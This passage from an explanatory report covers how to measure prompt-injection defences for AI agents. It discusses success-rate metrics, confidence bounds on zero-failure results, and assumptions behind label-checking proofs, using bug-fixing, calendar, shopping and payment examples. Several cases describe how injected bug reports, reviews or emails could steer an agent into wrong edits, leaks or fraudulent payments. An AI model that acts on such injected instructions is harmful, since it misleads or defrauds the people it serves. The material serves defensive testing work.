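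Seip and colleagues judge each outcome by inspecting the final state of the computer and its applications. This is more reliable than reading the agent's own account, but it can still give the wrong result. In some of their GitLab tasks, the agent should decline an outsider's request, so success means that nothing has changed. An agent that crashed at the start would therefore appear to have completed the task.

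A language model's output can vary between runs, so each attack needs several runs, and the tester has to decide how to combine the results. Seip and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works in any of three runs, which gives a success rate of 43.6% against the unprotected agent with Qwen. The completion and harmless failure rates imply that the attack worked in roughly 29% of individual runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have succeeded at least once on about 64% of tasks. The reported rate is much lower because repeated runs of the same task tended to have the same result, so three runs of one attack provide much less information than three different attacks.

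Jacob and colleagues used a higher threshold for their shopping agent, counting an attack as successful only if it worked in at least three of five runs. An attack that worked twice therefore counted as a failure, although an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success.

### When the metric misses the attack

The bug-fixing study by Jacob and colleagues shows how an attack success rate of zero can miss the attack that matters. They counted an attack as successful only if the unrelated file that the injection requested appeared in the submitted changes. Suppose a malicious bug report instead makes the quarantined agent return line 400 when the fault is on line 40. The agent edits the wrong function, no unrelated file appears, and the run counts as a successful defence.

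The 0% is a fair result for the question Jacob and colleagues asked, but someone who wants to endorse line numbers needs different measurements. The benchmark includes tests that check whether the bug is fixed, so a tester could compare the share of bugs fixed with and without misleading reports. Jacob and colleagues measured that share only in runs without attacks. A tester could also check how often the reported lines overlap with the lines the real fix changed.

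Their calendar study has a similar gap. Every private event description contained the marker "SCRTINFO", and an attack counted as successful only if that marker appeared in an email the agent sent. A meeting booked at a false time would not have counted, nor would a leak that left out the marker. The shopping study did better here because it checked whether the agent bought a different product, so a false review score that changed the purchase would have counted.

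Metrics can also count attacks as successful when they did no harm. Garby and colleagues describe a travel task in AgentDojo where CaMeL quoted hotel reviews word for word. The benchmark searches the output for the attacker's text, so it counted the quotation as a successful attack.

### What 78 failed attacks show

RTC-value contains 78 attacks, and none succeeded against SA-CUA. Suppose for now that the attacks were independent and that each had the same chance p of succeeding. The chance that all 78 fail is (1 − p)⁷⁸. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

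(1 − p)⁷⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/78) ≈ 3.8%

A quick approximation, called the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of attacks and also gives 3.8%. The rule is associated with a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) reports that they stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

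| Independent attacks, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 47 | 6.2% |
| 78 | 3.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

At a 3.8% success rate, a firm that faced 50 such attacks a year could still lose about two payments. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the number of trials needed to rule out a 1% success rate at 299.

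The 78 attacks are variants of six scenarios, so they are not independent. Forty of them concern the same Reddit thread about the same text-editor plugin. Treating each scenario as one trial gives a bound of 39%. The variants do differ, so a reasonable bound lies between that and the 3.8% calculated by treating all 78 attacks as independent.

Garby and colleagues handle repeated runs more carefully. With two of their models, all 141 runs in which an attack could plausibly have worked were safe. These were three runs each of 47 pairings of a task and an attack, so they based the interval on 47. They used the Wilson interval, whose upper limit after n trials without a success is

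z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence

This gives 7.6%, which is higher than the 6.2% in the table because the Wilson interval is two-sided. A test report should therefore state which method it used. Using all 141 runs would have given 2.7%.

The denominator of an error rate should also leave out cases where the error could not occur. *Bounded Loops* (2026) measured how often a check wrongly accepted defective test cases. An outside reviewer found that an earlier version had divided by all 271 cases, although only 209 were defective, and so had reported an upper bound of 1.4% instead of 1.8%.

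SA-CUA's result has a related weakness. As described earlier, masking alone stopped all but three of the 78 attacks, so the other 75 reveal almost nothing about endorsement. Kaur's formula puts a number on this. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds if the check is useless, and q₀ the chance if the check works. When n independent attacks all fail, the evidence in favour of the check, in bits, is

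n × |log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))|

If attacks succeed at a rate of q₁ = 3/78 without the check and q₀ = 0 with a working check, seeing all 78 fail with the check on provides about 4.4 bits of evidence that it works. Each bit doubles the odds. Two failed attacks that succeed 90% of the time without the check would provide 6.6 bits. A tester should therefore first run every attack with the check switched off, then concentrate on the ones that succeed.

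Even a well-calculated bound covers only attacks like those in the test. Kaur separately requires that the test resemble what the system will face in use, which is hard to arrange when attackers pick whatever works. The bound is also no longer valid if the developers fix each hole the test reveals and then run the same attacks again. They need a set of attacks that they did not use during development.

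### What a proof leaves to check

A proof, unlike a test, covers every input that meets its assumptions. The two successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' banking agent did not contradict their theorems, because the agent's plan had endorsed the attacker's payment details. Garby and colleagues state that if a plan doesn't use `endorse`, even a fully compromised model can do nothing that the tools' label checks forbid. Each use of `endorse` is an exception to this guarantee, so someone has to justify it separately.

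An auditor should test the assumptions that remain:

- **The labels are right at the source.** Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user may paste an outsider's text into a request, which the system then treats as trusted. They add that in the deployed form of FIDES, data with a forgotten label counts as trusted. A tester can send recognisable text through every channel and inspect the label it receives.
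- **Every consequential tool has its check.** The tester calls each tool with an untrusted value in each protected argument and confirms that the tool refuses.
- **The proof describes the software that runs.** Garby and colleagues prove their results about the actual interpreter, which is unusual. But they model all data sources as part of the program, and they list this as a limitation.
- **The theorem concerns the right property.** Their guarantee about secrets, for example, does not stop a program from endorsing a false account number.

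### The mail assistant's completed record

| | Category tag | Payee account number | Free-text note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | An email that anyone could have sent | The same email | The same email |
| Type | One of eight names | Ten digits | Free text |
| Chosen method | Type restriction, with limits on each branch | Comparison with the supplier register, or a phone call if there is no match | No endorsement; the planner passes the note on unread |
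| Evidence | None for the tag; the ledger and warehouse records limit what follows | The register entry for the supplier named on the open order | None |
| Actions unlocked | Paying a sum the ledger shows as owing, waiting for the warehouse's record, or forwarding the email to staff | One payment to that supplier, for the amount on the order | None; the warehouse staff may read it |
| Duration | Until the assistant finishes with that email | Until that payment goes out | The note is never trusted |
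| Who can revoke it | The accounts staff, by cancelling the queued action | The accounts staff, until they release the day's payments | Nobody needs to |
| Remaining attack | Branch steering: the sender can pick any of the eight tags | A wrong entry in the register, or a clerk who copies the number from the email instead of phoning | False news that misleads whoever reads it |
| Test | A stub returns each tag, for orders that are paid, unpaid and missing | A stub returns the awkward numbers listed above; staff also receive staged frauds | Notes with planted instructions, followed to every model that might read them |

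Testing the tag and the register comparison takes little statistics, because ordinary code decides what follows from each answer and a tester can check that code directly. Testing the clerk's phone call takes more. If the staff catch all of 60 staged frauds and the 60 decisions are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share they miss is 4.9%. If three clerks made all 60 decisions, the firm has learned mostly about those three people and should repeat the test when one of them leaves.
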